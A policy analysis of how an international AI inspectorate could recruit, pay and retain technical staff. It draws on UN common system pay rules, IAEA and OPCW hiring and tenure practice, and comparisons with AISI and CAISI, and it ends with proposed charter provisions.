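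UN staff are meant to earn 10% to 20% more than American federal employees in comparable jobs, after tax and allowing for living costs. According to ICSC (2026), the margin is now 17%, the level at which the ICSC starts to hold pay down. In February 2026 it set New York's pay index about 2% below the level that local prices implied and reduced the indices for all other cities by the same proportion. In July it proposed freezing New York pay until the end of 2028 while it studied whether the margin should be smaller, but the General Assembly will make the final decision. According to FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026), the president of a staff federation objected that a freeze during high inflation would damage morale.

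This system would be awkward for an AI inspectorate to adopt because it ties pay to the American federal civil service, regardless of what private employers offer. Federal salary limits already make recruitment harder for CAISI.

### What an inspector takes home

The system has five professional grades, P-1 to P-5, and two director grades above them, D-1 and D-2. Both the IAEA and the OPCW have advertised inspector jobs at P-3, and the OPCW has also advertised some at P-4.

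To calculate someone's pay, the organisation first deducts a "staff assessment", which works like an internal income tax. The rates in ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* are 17% on the first $50,000, 24% on the next $50,000, 30% on the next $50,000 and 34% on the rest. The lowest P-4 salary is $109,324, so the deduction is $23,297, which leaves $86,027. The organisation then adds a "post adjustment", a percentage of that net salary meant to offset differences in living costs between cities. In May 2026 it was 54.2% in Vienna and 48.7% in the Netherlands, according to ICSC's *Consolidated Post Adjustment Circular* (2026).

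The table applies these rates to the first salary step in three grades. One of them, D-2, is the grade of the OPCW's director of verification.

| Post | Gross salary | Net salary | Post adjustment | Total net pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-3, Vienna | $89,257 | $71,335 | $38,664 | about $110,000 (€94,000) |
| P-4, Vienna | $109,324 | $86,027 | $46,627 | about $132,700 (€113,300) |
| D-2, The Hague | $174,208 | $130,477 | $63,542 | about $194,000 (€165,700) |

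Host countries do not normally tax salaries from international organisations. The United States taxes its citizens on this pay, but the organisations normally reimburse the tax.

The tax treatment makes UN pay more competitive than it appears from gross salaries. The P-4 inspector's pay is worth about £98,000 at the circular's exchange rate. AISI's top technical salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000 after British income tax and National Insurance, so an inspector in the middle of the UN scale would take home more than AISI's best-paid researchers. Pension contributions narrow the gap, because UN staff pay them on a larger part of their income. The UN also helps some staff with rent and school fees.

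A D-2 director, who heads a division, takes home about £144,000 in The Hague. A researcher on Anthropic's lowest advertised London salary for alignment research takes home about £150,000 after tax, and receives shares as well. An inspectorate on UN pay could probably match AISI's offers without a special allowance, but not the laboratories' offers.

### Treaty bodies that pay more

Governments can set up an organisation outside the common system and pay its staff more. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty body in Paris, pays 26.0% more than the common system after tax, and the World Bank 30.2% more, according to ICSC. A 26% increase would bring the P-4 inspector's pay to about $167,000.

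CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has more in common with a technical inspectorate. Its member states set staff pay themselves and review it every five years against what competing employers offer. An AI inspectorate could use the same method and count the frontier AI laboratories among its competitors, though governments would be unlikely to match their pay.

Some ICSC members thought the comparison with the OECD and the World Bank unfair because those bodies have other sources of money. The World Bank earns income, while most UN bodies rely on compulsory contributions from their members. These ICSC members also argued that UN staff care more about the organisation's values than about money. AISI has offered extra pay as well as its mission, and the UN's values may not be enough on their own either, since several UN organisations told the commission that they had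 trouble attracting enough applicants from some countries.

### Geographical balance

Under the IAEA's Statute, the "paramount consideration" in hiring is efficiency, technical competence and integrity. Subject to that, the agency must pay due regard to members' financial contributions and to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule.

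The IAEA's senior managers review individual appointments to check that applicants from developing and under-represented countries get special attention, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). In the two years to June 2025, 131 applicants from unrepresented or under-represented countries reached the final stage with a recommendation, and 41% of them got an offer, up from 21% in the previous two years. The agency gives no figure for other applicants, so it is unclear whether nationality gave anyone an advantage.

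The IAEA's approach to geographical balance might favour recruitment from the frontier laboratories, most of whose staff live in a few countries. The agency compares each region's share of staff with its share of the budget, and only two regions fall short. The Far East, which includes China and Japan, is short by 52 people, and North America by 31. The United States alone pays about a quarter of the regular budget, but North Americans hold only 11% of the professional posts. An inspectorate using the same formula might therefore have to look for more American and Chinese engineers. A formula that gave every country an equal share would restrict their recruitment far more.

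Member states also influence recruitment in less formal ways. They negotiated for months over the IAEA's 2025 staffing resolution, according to *Philippines Helps Steer Global Consensus for Empowerment of Women and Developing Countries* (2025), an account by the Philippines, which drafted for the developing states. Sixteen governments have agreements to fund junior professionals at the agency, and together they paid for 57 in the two years to June 2025. Agency recruiters also visited 15 countries in person or online, usually at the government's invitation and expense.

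Governments lend experts too. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) that the IAEA filled some critical gaps with consultants, interns and experts, mainly from the United States, whose governments paid for them. The report also noted that the agency might need a government's approval to hire one of its citizens to analyse satellite images, because such people know secrets. A government can therefore block some appointments before the agency makes an offer. An inspectorate would face the same difficulty with anyone who had tested models on classified systems.

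### The time it takes to hire and train an inspector

GAO found that in 2005 the IAEA took six months on average to hire someone and often started looking only after the previous person had left. It needed more than two years to find a senior technician to analyse environmental samples. Fewer than 10% of applicants for inspector jobs in 2004 were well qualified. The agency wanted six years' nuclear experience and knowledge of uranium enrichment or fuel reprocessing, which only a few countries could supply. Private companies wanted the same people. Experience of training frontier AI models is similarly concentrated.

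These figures are old. The agency says it has since tried to hire faster, but its 2025 staffing report does not give an average hiring time. It received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy, though probably few came from people with rare skills.

The OPCW has also been slow at times. OPCW's *Inspector* (2017), a notice for chemists and production specialists, stayed open from 3 February to 28 May, so the first applicants waited almost four months for the deadline. OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* (2026) shows that the organisation more recently had to advertise again for its director of verification, but it gives no reason.

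New inspectors then need training. The IAEA's vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) required recruits to be available for a six-month course from March to August 2026. IAEA officials told GAO that inspectors and engineers usually took one to two years to become fully capable. A researcher who came for two years, as researchers at AISI often do, might leave just as they became fully capable. Someone who already understood the models might learn faster, but would still have to learn the legal side of inspection, such as what inspectors may ask for and how to record evidence.

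The IAEA uses consultants, who are often available at short notice, for urgent or short tasks. It had 280 consultants in June 2025, alongside 1,136 regular professional staff, and has tightened their contracts to prevent conflicts of interest. Consultancy could be a practical way to bring in experienced laboratory staff who would not spend years in Vienna, although an inspected state might object to a consultant who planned to return to a competing company.

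### Limits on length of service

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation", and its professional staff can normally serve for no more than seven years. The 2017 inspectors' notice offered a two-year contract with six months' probation, with any renewals subject to the seven-year limit. A fixed limit frees posts for people from other countries and stops a small group from running the organisation for decades. However, the OPCW has to replace at least one-seventh of the staff subject to the limit each year.

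OPCW member states have repeatedly made exceptions to the organisation's tenure limit to preserve expertise. In a decision on rehiring inspectors, OPCW (2022) recalled earlier warnings that the organisation needed to maintain its knowledge of how to verify chemical weapons. Former inspectors can return for up to three years, according to OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*. In 2023 member states let the Director-General keep up to ten people beyond the limit, one year at a time, for up to three years.

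A further decision in March 2025 allows the Director-General to open selected posts to former staff, who compete with other candidates and can then serve another seven years (OPCW, 2025). They should normally have been away for at least three years and can return only once. Returning staff may fill no more than 20 posts at any time. The executive council will review the arrangement in 2027.

Governments wanted to keep the OPCW a non-career organisation but still created three separate exceptions to the limit, which is good evidence that it caused a serious loss of expertise. None of these decisions measures the size of that loss. The newest exception restores expertise slowly, since an expert who leaves must normally wait three years before returning.

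The IAEA's rotation policy also normally limits professional staff to seven years, but with many more exceptions. The agency expects 360 of its 1,136 professional staff to leave over the next seven years, 277 because they will reach retirement age and 83 because they are on their final contract. If the seven-year limit applied to everyone, nearly all 1,136 would have to leave in that time. In the two years to June 2025, 249 people left, or about 11% of the staff a year, which suggests an average stay of roughly nine years.

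In its audit, GAO attributed the IAEA's loss of expertise to the retirement age rather than to rotation. Of the 75 senior inspectors and managers, 38 were due to retire within five years. One of them had worked at the agency for 25 years and had led a section in each of its three inspection divisions. In 2003 the agency asked the United States for a specialist in environmental samples, then refused to hire the person proposed because he was 62. The United States instead hired him as a part-time consultant to the agency, at greater cost. In a follow-up note, GAO reported that member states had later agreed to raise the retirement age.

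A seven-year limit would probably do less harm to an AI inspectorate's technical skills than to the OPCW's. Chemical weapons change slowly, while someone who left a laboratory in 2019 would know little about training a model in 2026 unless they had kept up. Most laboratory recruits would also leave before reaching the limit. The inspectorate would still lose the people who had learned how to conduct an inspection and deal with an uncooperative government, so it would make sense to exempt some senior inspectors from the start.

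### Independence and the refusal of inspectors

Both the IAEA's Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid staff to seek or take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Staff have immunity from legal action over their official work. OPCW inspectors on a mission also have protections modelled on those of diplomats, so the inspected state may not arrest them or seize their papers and samples.

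These rules cannot remove the pressure on someone who expects to go home and work for their government again. Short contracts increase this pressure, as they do for AISI testers who hope to join a laboratory. During the ICSC's pay review, some participants noted that the UN common system offers neither the job security nor the career progression of a typical national civil service.

An inspected state also has some control over who inspects it. The OPCW sends governments the names of its inspectors, and a government has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it. It can object to an inspector later, but not after the OPCW has announced an inspection that the person will join. The IAEA also needs a state to accept each inspector. If refusals make inspections impossible, each organisation can take the matter to its governing body.

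A state can weaken an inspectorate by rejecting its inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, including experts in uranium enrichment. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran did not have to prove that any of them had done anything wrong.

Former laboratory staff would be the most obvious candidates for a state to reject as AI inspectors. A government could refuse everyone who had worked for a foreign competitor of its own companies, and it might sincerely fear that they would pass on commercial secrets. An inspectorate with only three people who understood a certain kind of training run could lose all of them this way. The inspectorate would therefore need more experts than the work required, drawn from several countries and companies,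 and a limit on how many one state could refuse.

### Money and the dismissal of José Bustani

The IAEA pays all its inspectors' salaries from compulsory contributions. It does not use voluntary donations because governments can withdraw them, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024). This keeps inspectors from depending on a single donor, but it limits how many the agency can employ. Since the 1980s, its members have mostly let the regular budget rise only with inflation, and sometimes by less. For 2023, the agency calculated that it needed a 9.9% increase to keep up with prices, but its members approved 4.9%.

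In June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, 55 more than two years earlier, because tight budgets had delayed recruitment. The agency would lose about a quarter of its regular budget if the United States stopped paying its share. A treaty can require a state to pay, but the organisation may wait months or years for the money, and it must pay salaries every month.

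Keeping inspectors permanently at a site requires an especially large staff. Japan is building a nuclear fuel plant where the IAEA will probably need three more inspectors on duty at all times. According to GAO, the agency would have to add eight or nine inspectors to fill those three posts, because people need rest, leave and time for other duties. At the same ratio, an AI inspectorate would need nearly 30 inspectors to keep two permanently at each of five laboratories.

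A powerful member state can also try to remove an organisation's head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General, and member states had unanimously reappointed him until 2005. In early 2002 the United States, the largest contributor, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. The organisation was short of money and had cut back its inspections. Bustani said the real reason for the demand was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to inspectors while the American government was considering war.

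A motion of no confidence failed in the executive council that March. The United States then called a special conference of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The required two-thirds majority excluded abstentions, so the votes of fewer than half the states taking part were enough to remove him.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the Tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. The judges reasoned that the head of an international organisation could not be independent if member states could end the appointment whenever they liked. They awarded him the pay he would have earned for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. He did not get his job back, and the OPCW had replaced him as Director-General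 about a year before the ruling.

Bustani still had more protection than Collin Burns, whom the White House could remove from CAISI within days and without a vote. To remove Bustani, the United States needed months of diplomacy and the support of 47 other countries. A court later reviewed the decision, but it did not rule until 15 months after he had left office. An inspectorate's treaty could list the only grounds for dismissing its head and let a tribunal suspend a dismissal until it had heard the case.

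## Applying the lessons to a multinational inspectorate

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco decides to leave and check AI models for a public body. She is Brazilian, has eight years' experience and owns shares in the company. AISI could hire her within months, CAISI could not hire her at all, and an inspectorate with UN-type rules would probably take most of a year. Her case helps test which of the institutes' methods an inspectorate could copy.

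### One engineer and three employers

The comparison assumes that the candidate earns $440,000, the middle of the range OpenAI advertises for agent safety research, and holds $3 million of vested Anthropic shares. She applies in January 2027, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) would put her on its top pay level. The comparison also assumes that the inspectorate is in Vienna, has Brazil as a member and copies the IAEA's employment rules. Assuming that CAISI, AISI and the inspectorate all have a suitable vacancy is generous, because CAISI was not hiring in autumn 2026 and AISI listed no open technical jobs on its careers page in November.

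The CAISI column shows what a US citizen with the same career could expect. An asterisk marks a further assumption.

| | AISI | CAISI | UN-type inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible? | Yes, with a sponsored visa | No (US citizens only) | Yes |
| Time to hire | 2–4 months* | 3–6 months* | 7–10 months, including one month of advertising* |
| Pay | £145,000, about £89,000 after tax | Up to $197,200 before tax | About £98,000 after tax |
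| Vetting | Basic checks first; more after about two years in Britain | Security clearance for some work | Background checks, then acceptance by each inspected state |
| Shares | Sell, or avoid work affecting Anthropic* | Disclose within 30 days; sell or stand aside if there is a conflict | Sell* |
| Contract | Two years | Up to four years | Three years at first, normally seven at most |

She now keeps roughly $260,000 a year after federal and Californian tax, and would keep about half that at either AISI or the inspectorate. The inspectorate would pay slightly more than AISI, and much more if it could appoint her one grade higher, at P-5. A 2026 vacancy for a senior inspector at the IAEA offered at least $156,914 a year free of tax, or about £116,000, which is 30% more than AISI's best-paid researchers take home. But P-5 requires ten years' relevant experience, and she has eight. This rule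 suits nuclear engineering better than AI, where hardly anyone has spent ten years training large language models. An inspectorate would do better to set grades by technical tests.

The hiring time comes from the IAEA's *Professional staff* page, which says that vacancies take an average of six to nine months to fill after the application deadline. If the inspectorate also gave her a six-month course, as the IAEA does, she would carry out her first inspection 13 to 16 months after applying. By then she could have finished about half of a two-year appointment at AISI.

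Slow hiring at the inspectorate would have an accidental advantage, because she could sell nearly all her Anthropic shares before or soon after she started. The last of the company's restrictions on share sales should end around November 2027. If she joined AISI in the spring, she might have to avoid working on Anthropic's models for six to eight months, up to a third of her contract. She would pay tax on the sale in either job, since the American rule that postpones this tax covers only federal employees.

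The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also less open to her than its nationality rule suggests. In September 2026, its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement invited applicants of any nationality but stated a "strong preference" for people eligible for a Counter Terrorism Check. Eligibility usually requires two years of living in Britain, so she would start at a disadvantage.

An engineer recruited from an American AI company would face difficulties at the inspectorate after she was hired. At the IAEA, the Board of Governors must approve new inspectors, and then each state has to accept them. If China refused her under a similar rule, and the inspectorate kept her away from her former employer, Anthropic, she could not inspect some of the most important sites.

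### What the proposals assume about staff

Published proposals for an AI inspectorate describe its powers in far more detail than its staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would create a Coalition Technical Body with seven divisions under a Director-General, but the article that sets up this body has no rules on recruiting or paying staff.

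The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site inspectors representing the United States and China. The inspectors would check that the training code used only approved techniques, so they would need to understand the code well enough to notice anything hidden in it.

This could require many inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^22 operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, a price many universities and small companies could afford. If there were 1,000 such runs a year, and each took a week of one inspector's time from each side, the two countries would need about 45 inspectors between them. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, but all 45 would have to be able to audit training code, and CAISI probably has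 fewer than 45 staff.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW but leave how to staff it for later work. They warn against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on staff tenure, and they compare the $80,000 to $130,000 that international inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn on frontier models. They also argue that arms control recruits from fields with few private alternatives. This slightly overstates the contrast, because American auditors found in 2005 that private companies wanted the same nuclear specialists as the IAEA, but the difference in pay is much larger in AI.

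Other proposals mostly assume that inspectors will be available. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that inspectors would need specialised knowledge of AI and how companies develop it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates possible methods on effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost. It has no separate criterion for the availability of staff, although a shortage would affect at least setup speed and cost.

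*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an International AI Agency could grow out of the network of national institutes and the AI summits, and would try out data centre inspections at a late stage. It could presumably borrow its first inspectors from the institutes. AISI perhaps has enough people to lend a few, but CAISI does not.

The number of laboratory experts an inspectorate needed would depend on who did the testing. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) found that technical specialists make up over 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products itself. Public bodies that oversee private auditors can employ more generalists. About 90 of AISI's roughly 250 staff were technical in August 2025, according to Transformer. An inspectorate could manage with a smaller share of technical staff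 if it supervised private testing firms, but those firms would then have to recruit from the laboratories, and some would also want the laboratories as customers.

### Hiring rules, pay and shares

An inspectorate could copy only part of AISI's advance permission to hire quickly. Its charter could easily allow a set number of fast appointments, with technical tests and regular reports, but the regulator would be harder to reproduce. The Civil Service Commission increased AISI's allowance as the institute improved its procedures, an approach the Commission called "earned autonomy", and it had no stake in whom AISI hired. The states that make up an inspectorate's governing council would have a stake, and some might agree to a larger allowance only in return for jobs for their own citizens. The charter should therefore set the first allowance and the conditions for increasing it, and have an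 outside auditor check whether the inspectorate has met those conditions.

For urgent needs, an inspectorate could keep a register, as the IAEA does, of people available for assignments of less than a year. Our engineer would be unwise to give up her job for such a short assignment, but it might suit someone between jobs.

The inspectorate could adopt a pay supplement for technical staff in full if it stayed outside the UN common system. Raising our engineer's pay to the $260,000 she takes home now would cost about $127,000 a year, though it would not replace her unvested shares. The same supplement for 100 people would cost $12.7 million a year, or 15% of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress estimates a fully equipped CAISI would need. Member states could afford this, but some of their diplomats would resent inspectors who earned more than ambassadors.

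Open nationality rules would transfer well to hiring but less well to inspections. According to its 2025 staffing report, the IAEA can recruit from all 180 member states but employs citizens of only 108. An inspectorate could be more open than AISI in practice, because it would not have to wait for one country's security service to vet people. But the states being inspected would have to accept each inspector, and AISI's experience doesn't show how often they would refuse.

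Requiring inspectors to sell their shares is the easiest lesson to apply. It transfers fully because it needs no special relationship with a government. An inspectorate has even more reason than AISI to insist on it, and should be stricter about delays. DSIT's terms for one AI adviser required "reasonable endeavours" to sell a stake in the AI company Faculty, and left the two sides to decide what to do if the adviser could not sell within six months. An inspected state could use such an arrangement to dispute a finding. It would be safer to hand unsold shares to an independent trustee and fix, on the day of appointment, the price the inspector will receive for them, as DSIT did for Ian Hogarth.

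### Leadership and political support

A respected senior scientist probably helps an inspectorate recruit technical staff, but the inspectorate should not delay its other hiring until it finds one. When the EU was looking for a lead scientific adviser, Petropoulos and Reddel predicted in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the AI Office would struggle to attract technical staff without a well-qualified scientist in that post. The Office did struggle, but its safety unit recruited people from Google, Oxford and AISI while the posts of lead scientific adviser and head of safety were both vacant.

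An inspectorate might take longer than AISI did to fill its senior posts. The IAEA's member states have asked it to appoint more people from developing and under-represented countries, "particularly at the senior and policy-making levels". Governments care most about the nationality of the people at the top, so an inspectorate would have the least freedom in senior appointments, where AISI benefited most from being able to choose whom it liked. I think this lesson partly applies to an inspectorate.

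At AISI, a scientist and an administrator lead jointly and are meant to be equals. An international inspectorate would need to change this arrangement, because rival states might each claim one of the posts, and a disagreement between the two leaders could then block a finding. Somebody also has to be responsible for telling a government that it has broken the agreement. A single Director-General could do that, while a chief scientist kept the final say on technical conclusions and remained free of most of the administration.

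AISI benefited from closeness to a head of government, but a multinational inspectorate could not. If it seemed close to either the American or the Chinese president, it would lose the other country's trust. AISI's political backing brought it money, computing power and exemptions from hiring rules. An inspectorate would have to get these from its treaty before it opened.

### Access to unreleased models

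AISI can offer recruits the chance to examine several companies' models before release. Whether an inspectorate could offer the same depends on what the agreement allows companies to build. Scher and colleagues propose a limit on computing power slightly below what was used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Under their treaty, inspectors would see few new frontier models, and our engineer would mostly examine systems weaker than the ones she works on now.

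A looser agreement would leave more for inspectors to see, but their access might be limited. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests giving them enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run without showing them exactly what tasks a company is working on. They would also be bound by secrecy, so they could publish less than AISI's researchers do. The attraction of early access therefore transfers in part under a loose agreement and hardly at all under a strict one. An inspectorate could instead offer the legal right to find out how the models were trained, which AISI does not have and some engineers would find more interesting than early access.

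### Whether states would trust the inspectors

AISI has never had to persuade a foreign government to accept its findings about that government's own companies. Arms control offers some evidence, although none of it concerns AI. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification arrangements from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. The states inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements that involved only two states. An international organisation did the inspecting in nearly half of the arrangements that involved more.

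International organisations handled only 21% of the arrangements but 9 of the 13 "challenge" inspections, which look into a suspected breach. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when relations are hostile. They may be right, but 13 cases is a small sample. Large treaties also tend to have both an organisation and a right to request challenge inspections, so having one need not have led to the other.

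The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids the problem by letting the United States and China each send its own inspectors. In an earlier arrangement of this kind, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. China would not need to trust an engineer from Anthropic, because it would have its own inspector present. But the United States would probably send only citizens with security clearance, so our Brazilian engineer could not apply, and the American side would be recruiting from the same pool as CAISI.

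A government may distrust former staff of even its own country's laboratories, as the White House distrusted Collin Burns. His removal from CAISI came during an unusually bitter dispute, so it may be a poor guide to calmer times. Still, if the US government would not accept an American from Anthropic, the Chinese government might well object to a Brazilian from the same company.

An inspectorate could reduce these suspicions by sending teams drawn from different countries and companies and requiring every member to sign the report. The IAEA moves its inspectors between divisions, partly to keep them impartial. Neither method would satisfy a government that wanted a reason to reject the result.

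### Whether companies would let them in

AISI's record is mildly encouraging for a multinational inspectorate. Its red team works with former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and sends its findings to all three companies, which still give AISI access to their models. Companies therefore seem willing to let former employees of their competitors test how their models behave.

Training methods are more sensitive, and AISI does not see them. Under the Scher draft, a developer would have to report all its training code and data before any monitored run. An engineer who had worked for a competitor would understand which parts were valuable. She could follow every rule about confidential documents and still remember a good idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying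 the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies could do the same, and might well succeed before any inspector was hired.

The obvious safeguards conflict. Suppose an inspectorate had 20 former laboratory staff, four from each of five companies. If it barred them from inspecting their old employers, it would still have 16 available to inspect each company. If it also let companies refuse anyone from a competitor, it would have none left. A charter can therefore include the first rule but not the second.

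Limiting what inspectors see would be a better protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could watch a company's own researchers carry out evaluations. It also notes that it is difficult to give inspectors enough access to be sure they are watching the right model without creating a security risk. Inspectors would still need laboratory experience to notice when a company is deliberately testing its model badly.

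### Whether testers would inspect sites

Working as a researcher at AISI is very different from working as an inspector at the IAEA. AISI offers its researchers hybrid working, opportunities to publish and freedom to pursue their own research. The IAEA's vacancy notice for a senior inspector lists travel, weekend work and carrying cumbersome equipment, and requires a driving licence. AI inspectors would avoid the radiation checks that IAEA inspectors undergo, but under the draft treaty they would travel to data centres and, at first, have continuing physical access to the chips.

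Some of an inspectorate's work would resemble policing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses interviewing researchers and searching properties, files and computers, possibly with a warrant from an international judge accepted by the host country. Engineers who enjoy finding flaws in models may not want to search the laptops of people much like their former colleagues.

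No institute has asked its staff to do this, so there is no evidence on how many would. The inspectorate could rely less on people with laboratory experience by dividing the work. Data centre technicians and former customs or nuclear inspectors could count chips and check seals. People with laboratory experience could test models and read code, and travel only when something looked wrong. Even the IAEA's senior inspectors take part in inspections only "on a limited basis". Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want remote monitoring to be the main method, with site visits as a second layer. They found that international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

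### Mission or a supportive government

An optimistic reading of AISI's record is that a worthwhile mission and flexible rules are enough to attract experts. Hogarth told Reuters that AISI compared its salaries with industry's but that its experts had come for "more than a high salary", according to Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*. If he is right, an inspectorate could also recruit well, because its mission would be at least as important as AISI's and its charter could contain the same rules.

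A pessimistic reading is that AISI succeeded because one government wanted it to. Britain gave it £100 million at the start, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer. The AI Office also had an important mission, but it recruited under rules set by 27 countries. CAISI had a mission and could hire quickly, but it had little money.

The pessimists explain the past better. All three cases had a mission, but only AISI grew quickly. Flexible rules mattered a great deal, but AISI had them because a government was prepared to argue for them. An inspectorate could still succeed. States would sign a serious AI agreement only if their leaders were very worried, and worried leaders might accept terms on pay and hiring that they would reject today. They would have to settle those terms in the treaty, before the worry faded.

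A strict agreement would also change the job market. If governments banned the largest training runs, laboratories would need fewer people to build models, and their shares would probably fall. An engineer might find her project cancelled and her unvested shares worth much less. The pay gap is therefore a bigger obstacle under a loose agreement, such as one that let companies continue as now but with independent checks. Some engineers who lost their jobs to a treaty would not want to enforce it, but an inspectorate would need only a small fraction of those laid off.

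### Provisions for a founding charter

The thresholds below are rough judgements, and an inspectorate should adjust them once it has its own figures.

| Provision | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| A fixed allowance of fast technical appointments, with blind-marked tests and published results | Offers take more than three months, or most recruits come from one company |
| A technical pay supplement outside the UN common system, reviewed every year against laboratory pay | More than a third of preferred candidates refuse because of pay |
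| Grades set by demonstrated skill instead of years of experience | Strong laboratory applicants keep getting junior grades |
| One Director-General, with a chief scientist who has the final say on technical findings | The scientist's post is empty for six months, or reports change after the scientist approves them |
| Recruitment from every member state, and a limit on how many inspectors a state may refuse | One state repeatedly refuses people from the same country or company |
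| Sale of laboratory shares through an independent trustee, at a price fixed on appointment | Inspectors miss inspections while they wait for a sale |
| No inspections of a former employer, and a paid waiting period before joining an inspected company | Companies demand a veto over competitors' former staff, or inspectors report job talks only after accepting an offer |
| First contracts of at least three years, with exemptions from any service limit for some experienced inspectors | More than a quarter of technical staff are in the last year of their contracts |
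| Separate careers for model testers and site inspectors | Testers leave soon after their first long period of travel |
| Compulsory contributions set several years ahead, with a cash reserve | Managers leave posts empty to save money |
| Dismissal of the Director-General only on listed grounds, with a tribunal able to suspend it | A large contributor withholds money until the head resigns |
| A right to publish methods and results that would not help attackers or reveal trade secrets | A year passes without a technical publication |
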